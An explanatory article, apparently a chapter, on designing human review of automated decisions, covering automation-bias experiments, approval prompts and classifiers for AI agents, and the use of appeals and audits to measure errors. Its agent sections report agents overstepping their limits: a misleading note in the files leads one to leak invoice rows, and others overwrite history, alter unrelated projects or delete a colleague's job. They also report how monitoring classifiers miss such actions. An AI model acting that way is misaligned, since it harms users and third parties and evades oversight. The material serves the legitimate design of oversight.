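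A daily cap protects the time for each review. With a cap of 20 cases, each of the agency's reviewers would spend five hours a day on 15-minute reviews and have an hour left for long cases and rest. If cases vary widely in length, the agency should cap hours instead. Otherwise, reviewers who receive several difficult files will have to rush them, and everyone will prefer the short ones. Managers must not treat the cap as a target, since a reviewer who finishes 12 difficult cases properly has done her job.

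The cap leaves 100 cases a day that nobody can review in time, so the agency has to decide beforehand what happens to them. If the decision is to end someone's insurance, the person could stay insured by default. By the earlier comparison of harms, this default is better if 12 per cent of these decisions are wrong and a month wrongly without insurance is more than about seven times as bad as a month's cover for someone who isn't entitled to it.

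This default can't continue indefinitely, because after 20 working days 2,000 people would be waiting for a decision. Once, say, 500 cases are unreviewed, the agency could stop the software from proposing that type of termination until the reviewers catch up. A senior official would then have to choose between paying for more reviewers, repairing the software and accepting fewer terminations.

If the agency instead lets the software's decision stand, it should record the case as unreviewed and tell the claimant so. In Europe it may also have to provide the safeguards for solely automated decisions. The agency should also publish the number of unreviewed cases each month, which will make it harder for managers to promise everyone human review while employing only enough people to review two thirds of the cases.

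## Give reviewers evidence they can check for themselves

A reviewer with 15 minutes for a case can still waste them if she sees only the software's conclusion and explanation. For the student in the earlier Robodebt example, the screen might show "Debt: $3,250. Income of $19,500 a year is $750 a fortnight, and the limit is $250." Every figure is correct, and the explanation describes exactly how the software reached its result. But the student owes nothing, and the reviewer can't discover that from a screen that shows only the student's average income.

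The software's reasons don't help a reviewer test its conclusion because the reasons and the conclusion come from the same records and method. A false record or a bad method makes both wrong. The reviewer needs evidence that the software didn't produce, such as a payslip. A person who approves an AI agent's command after reading only the agent's summary has the same problem.

### What a review file should contain

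A useful file has six kinds of content. The last column gives what each might have contained in Davis's case.

| Content | What the reviewer can do with it | Davis's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | Compare the software's entries with the original documents | An older form with her real address |
| The rule applied | Apply the written policy by hand | The deadline for returning a form |
| Missing or conflicting data | Go straight to the doubtful fact | A note that nobody had confirmed the address |
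| Known failure conditions | Look for faults that have occurred before | A warning that the software sometimes fills in wrong addresses |
| The person's own account | Learn what no record contains | Her statement that she had never lived there |
| Data and system at the time of the decision | See what the software had to work with | The address on file that day and the software version |

Software can find many conflicts by itself. The EDPS gives the example of income records that disagree with what a claimant declared, and wants the system to alert a person and hand over the case if necessary. The alert will save more time if it puts the two figures side by side, each with a link to its source.

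Missing data is harder to notice than a conflict. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) addresses this problem with software that compares an organisation's security policies with a standard list of requirements. A policy may say that someone must regularly review who has access to the computers, without saying who or how often. That passage is relevant to the requirement but not sufficient to meet it. The software displays the passage, classes the requirement as fully, partly or not covered, and lists what is missing. Saha and Shukla compared its classifications with experts' at two organisations, and it scored 89 and 82 per cent on a measure that combines missed and mistaken classifications. This comparison doesn't show that reviewers catch more errors with such a list. But a benefits agency could use the same approach, for example by displaying "No proof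 that the claimant received the form".

Reviewers need a copy of the data as it was when the decision was made, because people later correct records. Suppose a caseworker enters Davis's real address in March and a hearing officer opens the file in April. Without the old entry, the officer would see the right address and a record that the state had sent a letter, and might conclude that Davis had ignored it.

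### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Access to the original evidence doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use it well. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each image, they saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

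| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the reviewers could see the image, yet when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly. When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that checked only those cases could not have told its best reviewers from its beginners.

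*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages to ordinary practice because the AI was simulated. Each radiologist's two scores also come from different mammograms, so harder images may explain part of the gap, but hardly a drop of 60 percentage points.

Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI marked where it had found the supposed aneurysm, so an expert could look at that vessel and recognise a harmless variation. A suggested BI-RADS category doesn't direct the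 reader to any particular part of the image. This may explain the difference between the two studies, although the second had only nine readers.

### Doctors and an AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a system begins to fail. The paper describes the 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

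Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, after learning that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

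Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers expected the second group to do better.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the recommendation. Participants who saw the recommendation before judging rejected it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who judged first.

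The second group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate, so harder recordings can't explain the decline. From the second block on, participants' final answers were on average less accurate than their initial answers, so they would have done better without the AI.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

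The experiment shows no benefit from judging first, but it is weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, and chance would not easily explain the difference. But each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so the 12.5-percentage-point gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance. Real systems also rarely go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor normally knows more about a patient than one sound.

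One doctor sees too few cases to recognise a gradual decline in a system's performance. A hospital can spot it much sooner by combining results from all its doctors, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to watch for malfunctions. The file should also give the system's recent accuracy, because reviewers may otherwise keep trusting a figure from pre-launch tests long after it stops being true.

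### Why judging first seemed to work earlier

The hope that judging first would help came partly from an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting an answer.

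When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once agreed with it in 64 per cent of their answers, against 48 per cent with cognitive forcing. The share of correct answers rose from 8 to 27 per cent with forcing. But people without any AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, which means that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right.

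The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the improvement is evidence that making people stop and think helps, but not that judging first works better than the other designs.

The two tasks also gave participants different things to check. The AI in the meal experiment listed the ingredients it had recognised. If it had missed the rice, someone who had already picked the rice could compare the list with the photograph and see the omission. The heart-sound system gave a one-word answer, and a participant who disagreed could only listen to the same recording again. This difference seems the most likely reason for the different results, though neither experiment tested it. Participants' confidence may also matter. Most people can recognise rice, while almost half of the participants in the heart-sound study had no professional experience, and all of them had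 heard that the AI was 96 per cent accurate.

Other studies give little reason to rely only on having reviewers judge first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants answered before they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall, and by 9.6 points among students.

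An organisation that keeps a reviewer's first answer can compare it with the software's. If the two differ, the organisation can ask another person or look for new evidence instead of having her reconsider the same file. It can also use the stored first answers to measure how accurate reviewers are without the software, which it needs to know to tell whether its reviewers and its software help each other.

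### Explanations of wrong recommendations

A common proposal is to add explanations to the software's output so that people can spot faulty reasoning. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested this with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes alone and sometimes with a simulated AI recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient, and a clinician who always picked the drug the experts rated highest would score 1.

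Clinicians scored 0.357 on their own and 0.299 when given a wrong recommendation. They scored 0.262 when the wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to it. With a correct recommendation they scored 0.384, which was not significantly better than working alone.

The explanation failed to protect clinicians from a wrong recommendation. Wrong recommendations led to a score of 0.262 with the explanation and 0.298 without it. This difference could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the explanation made the wrong recommendation more harmful.

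For one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, the system wrongly recommended venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against in such cases. A list of the facts behind the recommendation doesn't prompt a clinician to consider a fact the system ignored. Showing the drug's contraindications next to the patient's diagnoses would let her see the problem in seconds.

Written reasoning can also make people trust a system more than they should. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions about tutoring, participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the AI gave its reasoning in text. Highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect.

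### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the software reached its result. In the paper's example, finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if the software draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

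Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced them.

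*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea with mazes. The researchers expected people to check an answer when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem, and otherwise to accept it or work alone. A highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in the hardest mazes, but made no notable difference in the easy and medium ones. When the researchers replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, left, up", the benefit disappeared because the directions were tedious to follow. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

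These mazes were unusually easy to check, because every wrong route went through a wall. Some decisions at the invented benefits agency are almost as easy. If the software proposes to end a woman's insurance because two payslips add up to more than the income limit, the reviewer can open both and add the figures. But if it gives her an 82 per cent risk of fraud because of her occupation and a recent move, no document can settle whether she committed fraud. The reviewer can check whether the woman moved, but has to find evidence of fraud some other way.

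Some checks also work in only one direction. Fok and Weld point out that a route through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall, but there may still be another way out. Likewise, payslips can prove that a claimant earned too much, but they can't prove that no exemption applies to her. The file should therefore list the possible exemptions and record whether anyone has looked into each.

### Design choices and what they cost

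All these measures take time that the agency could spend on other cases. The table uses the agency's 120 reviews a day and invented times for each measure. The last column gives the rise in the catch rate needed to cover the cost of the extra time on a flagged case, which has a 12 per cent chance of being wrong. As before, an uncorrected error costs $1,000 and a minute of a reviewer's time costs 80 cents.

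| Measure | Extra time per case | Extra time per day | Rise in catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the recommendation until the reviewer has answered | 3 minutes | 360 minutes | 2 points |
| Display uncertainty | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Require a written reason for agreement | 2 minutes | 240 minutes | 1.3 points |
| Telephone the claimant | 10 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 6.7 points |

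The reviews already take 1,800 of the reviewers' 3,600 minutes. If the agency applied every measure to every case, it would use all 3,600, and the queue would soon become unmanageable.

Hiding the recommendation may also slow reviewers down. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists took 13 seconds per examination with AI and 21 without it. They raised fewer false alarms with the AI, but their sensitivity, the share of cancers they flagged, fell by 7 per cent. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from looking less carefully. If hiding every recommendation would slow reviews too much, the agency could hide those in the random sample and in the most harmful types of case.

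Displaying uncertainty takes little effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which a confidence score helped people decide how far to trust the AI. In the meal experiment, a message about the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A percentage also gives the reviewer nothing to investigate. A note such as "Address not confirmed since 2019" would be more useful because she can act on it.

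None of these experiments tested a rule that reviewers must give a reason when they agree. Such a rule would at least stop agreement from being the easier option, as it was for Poland's job centre advisers. The reason should refer to evidence, such as "payslip of 14 May shows $1,900", because reviewers can paste "I agree with the assessment" into every file. The agency could require reasons for a random fifth of agreements, which would take less than 50 minutes a day, provided that reviewers learned which cases it had picked only after they had agreed.

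Telephoning claimants costs the most, but it can supply facts that the agency doesn't have, which rearranging the screen can't do. A claimant may be mistaken or have a reason to lie, so the reviewer should ask for a document where one exists. On an unflagged case with a 2 per cent chance of error, a call would have to raise the catch rate by 40 percentage points to pay for itself. The agency should therefore normally reserve calls for cases in which nobody has confirmed the decisive fact.

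If there are 30 such cases a day, the calls take 300 minutes. The calls, hidden recommendations for every case and reasons for a fifth of them bring the reviewers' utilisation to about 70 per cent. Good links to the source documents could save some of that time. If they cut three minutes from each review, they would offset the time added by hiding the recommendation.

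## Place approvals for actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. A reviewer at the benefits agency examines one decision at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in a single task, and any of them could be reviewed. Most are trivial, though one mistaken deletion can destroy years of records.

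Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A misleading note in the files leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the approval prompt shows what went into the report.

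### Each action, the plan, the boundary or the result

An organisation can ask a person to approve the agent's plan, each action, any action that crosses a boundary, or the finished work. Actions that typically cross a boundary are spending money, publishing, deleting, and leaving a protected environment where mistakes affect nobody else.

| What the person approves | What they can catch | What they can miss | Interruptions |
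|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | A step that looks dangerous by itself | Harm from a combination of steps | Dozens or hundreds |
| The plan | A wrong goal or too broad a scope | Steps that the agent adds or gets wrong later | Usually one |
| Actions at a boundary | A payment, message or deletion that nobody wanted | Damage inside the boundary | A few |
| The finished work | Errors in the result | Effects that have already occurred | One |

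*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends, based on developers' experiences, that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. But an approved plan can't cover everything, because the agent may come across files or obstacles that neither it nor the user expected.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes boundary approval on a platform for scientific computing. By default, its agents can read logs and change files within the user's project without asking. They need confirmation to change anything outside the project and every time they submit a workflow.

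Checking only the finished work wastes time when an early mistake spoils everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, sometimes with checkpoints during the task and sometimes with one check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

Checking an agent's work every few steps can take less time overall than checking every step or only at the end. In a hypothetical task of 30 one-minute steps, each step has a 3 per cent chance of going wrong and each check takes two minutes. If a check reveals a mistake, the user corrects that step at once and the agent redoes the ones after it. The task takes 90 minutes with a check after every step, about 47 on average with a single check at the end, and about 42 with a check after every ten steps. If only 1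 per cent of steps went wrong, it would take about 37 minutes with a single check at the end and about 38 with a check after every ten steps. Intermediate checks therefore save less time as agents become more reliable, but a check before an irreversible step can be worth having even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems and found that, as of April 2026, all of them gave people some part in security decisions. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people limit where it could act, and 14 let them write rules for it. Since then, the AI company Anthropic has changed its coding agent, Claude Code, so that software handles most approvals by default.

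### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for that change, including a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

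Testers rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. An AI model that decides whether to block an action, called a classifier, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected. If the agent had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. In this study, adding a person to approve every action would have improved safety by about half a percentage point, but it would have required a prompt for each action.

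In ordinary use, people reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. They may well give plans more thought, but these rates don't show whether they judge plans more accurately. Most single actions are safe, so it could be right to approve 97 per cent of them. A user may also reject a sound plan just to add a detail. The figures come from a study with no planted dangerous plans, so they can't show whether people would catch one.

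Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so an independent test would be more convincing. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. The company's data from real use also favour the classifier, but they are weaker evidence because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that the company's safety software had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier.

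A clearly dangerous command is an easy test for a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of safe actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff.

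In October, Anthropic announced that automated checking would become the default in most of its other apps too. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems customers depend on.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Software can also refer suspicious actions to the user instead of blocking them, or apply rules that the user wrote in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both arrangements with requiring the user to approve every action. The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or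 buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

The first group approved or refused each action. For the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. All other actions went ahead automatically.

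| Arrangement | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers actions to the person | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The third group's time includes writing the rules, and its 13-second lead over the first group could easily be due to chance. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

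The rules gave little protection because they settled few decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreaching actions came back to them for approval during the day. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked about every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

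Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions without stopping any necessary ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would do later, so putting off the decision probably seemed careful. Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce, and letting them write narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

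In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved almost half of them. If the model had instead blocked all ten actions it referred, it would have stopped those seven, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. Whether blocking them all would be better depends on what the necessary actions were for and how easily the user could carry them out later.

The simulation had no real consequences. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone to even out the group sizes. In the original random sample, the rules group also blocked the least overreach, but it had only 16 members. In the full sample, its difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from the second did not. Overreach isn't always harmful. Thirty of the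 34 people who approved every action let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

Non-specialists in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6 per cent and Anthropic's professional testers caught 13.6 per cent, but their tasks were too different to show that the non-specialists are better reviewers. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overreached. The testers had to notice one technical command among many routine ones, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. The software's role also differed, because Anthropic's classifier blocked actions while Yan's model left the decision to the person. Yan's experiment therefore gives reason to doubt referral when users see little more than the action itself, but not to doubt automatic blocking.

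### What approval prompts leave out

Approval prompts often show a command when the person needs to know its effects. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't list the files that the script will change. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that might let them do so. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports, and users letting the agent act without asking contributed to 80. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these figures can't show how often agents cause damage.

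Prompts also seldom show whether the action can be undone. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose reversibility Zhong and colleagues could establish, 40 per cent caused at least some permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to repair.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that a prompt state whether the user can reverse the action, and how. At the benefits agency, a prompt might read "Deletes 214 draft letters. You can restore them for 30 days." If the letters had no backup, the prompt should warn the user and require a second confirmation.

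An agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. One of the practitioners gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Showing the original request next to the proposed action would make this easier to notice. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to refuse either a single action or the whole approach. A caseworker who refuses to let an agent open a medical file probably wants it to do the task without medical information, and the prompt should let her say so.

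Hossain and colleagues tested how to convey the combined effect of several steps. Each of 80 volunteers saw one type of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's original restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
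| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people for each prompt, that difference could be due to chance. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were forbidden, so people who rarely see one may do worse with any of these prompts.

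The researchers also built software that traces where the contents of each file came from, and tested it as a way to block actions. For one agent, attack runs that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while successful legitimate runs fell only from 104 to 100. When the software's records were incomplete, blocking every unclear case reduced the share of legitimate runs that succeeded to 77 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unclear cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

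Another solution is to let the agent work without making its changes permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This makes approval of finished work much more useful, because the user can examine the changes before they take effect. The file system can't take back a sent message or a disclosed password, so a person or an automatic check has to review those actions beforehand.

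### Deciding which actions go to whom

The organisation can sort an agent's possible actions before anyone uses it.

1. Forbid actions that nobody should approve in the middle of a task. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and administrators can add prohibitions of their own. The benefits agency might add switching off the agent's activity log.

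2. Allow actions that are easy to undo and affect only the user's own work, as well as reading information that isn't sensitive. Reading a claimant's bank records changes nothing, but it can still violate her privacy.

3. Check everything else automatically. The software should block clear violations and refer unclear cases. It also needs a point at which it stops trying: in Claude Code, three blocks in a row or 20 in one session bring back manual approval.

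4. Send each remaining action to the person who can answer the open question. The user knows whether it fits the task. The system's administrator knows whether it endangers the system or whether a backup exists. If it affects someone else's data or work, that person should decide.

The user often can't consent for other people affected by an agent's action. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague. A confirmation request would have helped only if it had named the job's owner.

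At the benefits agency, the procedure might give these results:

| Action | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a published benefit rule | It goes ahead | Nobody |
| Redraft a letter in the caseworker's folder | It goes ahead, and the system keeps the old version | The caseworker, when the letter is finished |
| Run a new script on copies of case files | Software checks it first | The caseworker, if the result is unclear |
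| Change who has access to a database | It waits | The system's administrator |
| Delete another team's spreadsheet | It waits | The head of that team |
| Share a claimant's medical record with a charity | It waits | The claimant, if the law allows sharing by consent |
| Send case files to an unknown address | The system refuses | Nobody during the task |

Some actions need two approvals. Deleting records from a shared database may require the administrator to confirm that there is a backup and the owner to confirm that nobody needs the records. If an owner doesn't reply, the agent should leave the action undone and continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

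Suppose the agency's staff give agents 50 tasks a day, each with 200 actions, and ten of those 10,000 actions are dangerous. If people spent 33 seconds on each action, as the volunteers did with the last type of prompt, approving them all would take about 92 hours a day, but the agency's ten reviewers have 60 hours between them. If a classifier performed as Anthropic's earlier version did, it would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. Examining all 48 for five minutes each would take four hours. As *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends, managers should count those hours as work and leave time for them. The classifier would still miss about two dangerous actions a day, so the agency should keep restorable copies of everything its agents can change and give each agent access only to the records its task requires.

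## Use appeals, audits and planted errors to test the review

Once the benefits agency's reviewers have good files and enough time, its managers still need to know whether they catch errors. The figure closest to hand is the override rate, the share of decisions that reviewers change. It depends on three things that the managers can't see:

override rate = share of decisions that are wrong × catch rate + share that are right × wrong-override rate

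Two offices that each review 1,000 decisions can therefore have the same override rate for opposite reasons.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong automated decisions | 22 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong overrides | 1 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 86% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 188 |

Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. If reviewers stop paying attention, they catch fewer errors, and managers may conclude that the software has improved.

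The override rate can still show that something has changed. Of the agency's flagged cases, 12 per cent are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of those errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the correct decisions should override about 10 per cent of flagged cases. If the rate drops to 2 per cent, either the software or the reviewers have changed, and someone needs to find out which.

Review time is informative only when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for 15 minutes may just be answering her email. Signatures are even less informative. An article on the legal site Mondaq notes that an approval record may not show what information the reviewer had or whether she made her own evaluation. Better records would help, but a reviewer can follow every step and still miss an error. To measure how often she catches errors,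 the agency needs to know the right answers.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Appeals are an easy way to get right answers because people who think a decision is wrong bring it back themselves. But appealed decisions aren't typical, because people choose whether to appeal.

Medicare Advantage plans show how large this problem can be. They are private plans that provide Medicare, the American public insurance for older people and some disabled people. Almost all members need prior authorisation for some services, which means the insurer must approve the treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full counts, for 2024. The last two numbers below are calculated from its percentages.

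| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denials, in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appeals | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Denials overturned, in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and overturned 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that denials rose or that first decisions improved.

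The appeal figures show only that between 9.3 and 97.8 per cent of the 2024 denials were mistakes. Insurers overturned four fifths of the denials that were appealed, but that was 9.3 per cent of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), and nobody appealed another 88.5 per cent. The low end of the range assumes that all the unappealed denials would have survived an appeal, and the high end assumes that none would have.

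A random sample of denials can show roughly how many were wrong. The US health department's inspector general sampled the denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimates that 13 per cent of them met Medicare's coverage rules, so Medicare itself would probably have approved the treatment. In 2019, according to KFF, people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals.

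These figures are compatible if people with a good case are much more likely to appeal. Suppose 130 out of 1,000 denials are wrong, and people appeal 75 of the 1,000. Insurers overturn 60 of those appealed denials, all of which were wrong, and uphold the other 15, which were right. Then people appealed 46 per cent of the wrong denials and under 2 per cent of the right ones. The real gap may be smaller, because insurers also reverse denials that looked right until a missing document arrived.

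The overturn rate also depends on who hears the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides first, and if it upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent body. Medicaid and the subsidised insurance marketplaces have no such step, and insurers there overturned only 47 and 43 per cent of appealed denials, respectively, in 2025. According to KFF, the inspector general suggests that insurers look harder at their denials when an outside body may review them. If so, a low overturn rate can be a sign of a weak appeal process.

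Appeals show the minimum share of denials that a second review would overturn. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. People appealed 18 per cent of the denials and insurers overturned 95 per cent of those, or about 17 per cent of all denials. That is a bad result even if every unappealed denial was right. For long-term care hospitals, insurers overturned only 36 per cent of appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. But they had denied 65 per cent of requests, and HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that investigators couldn't tell from the data how many of these denials were inappropriate.

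### What an appeal needs in order to correct errors

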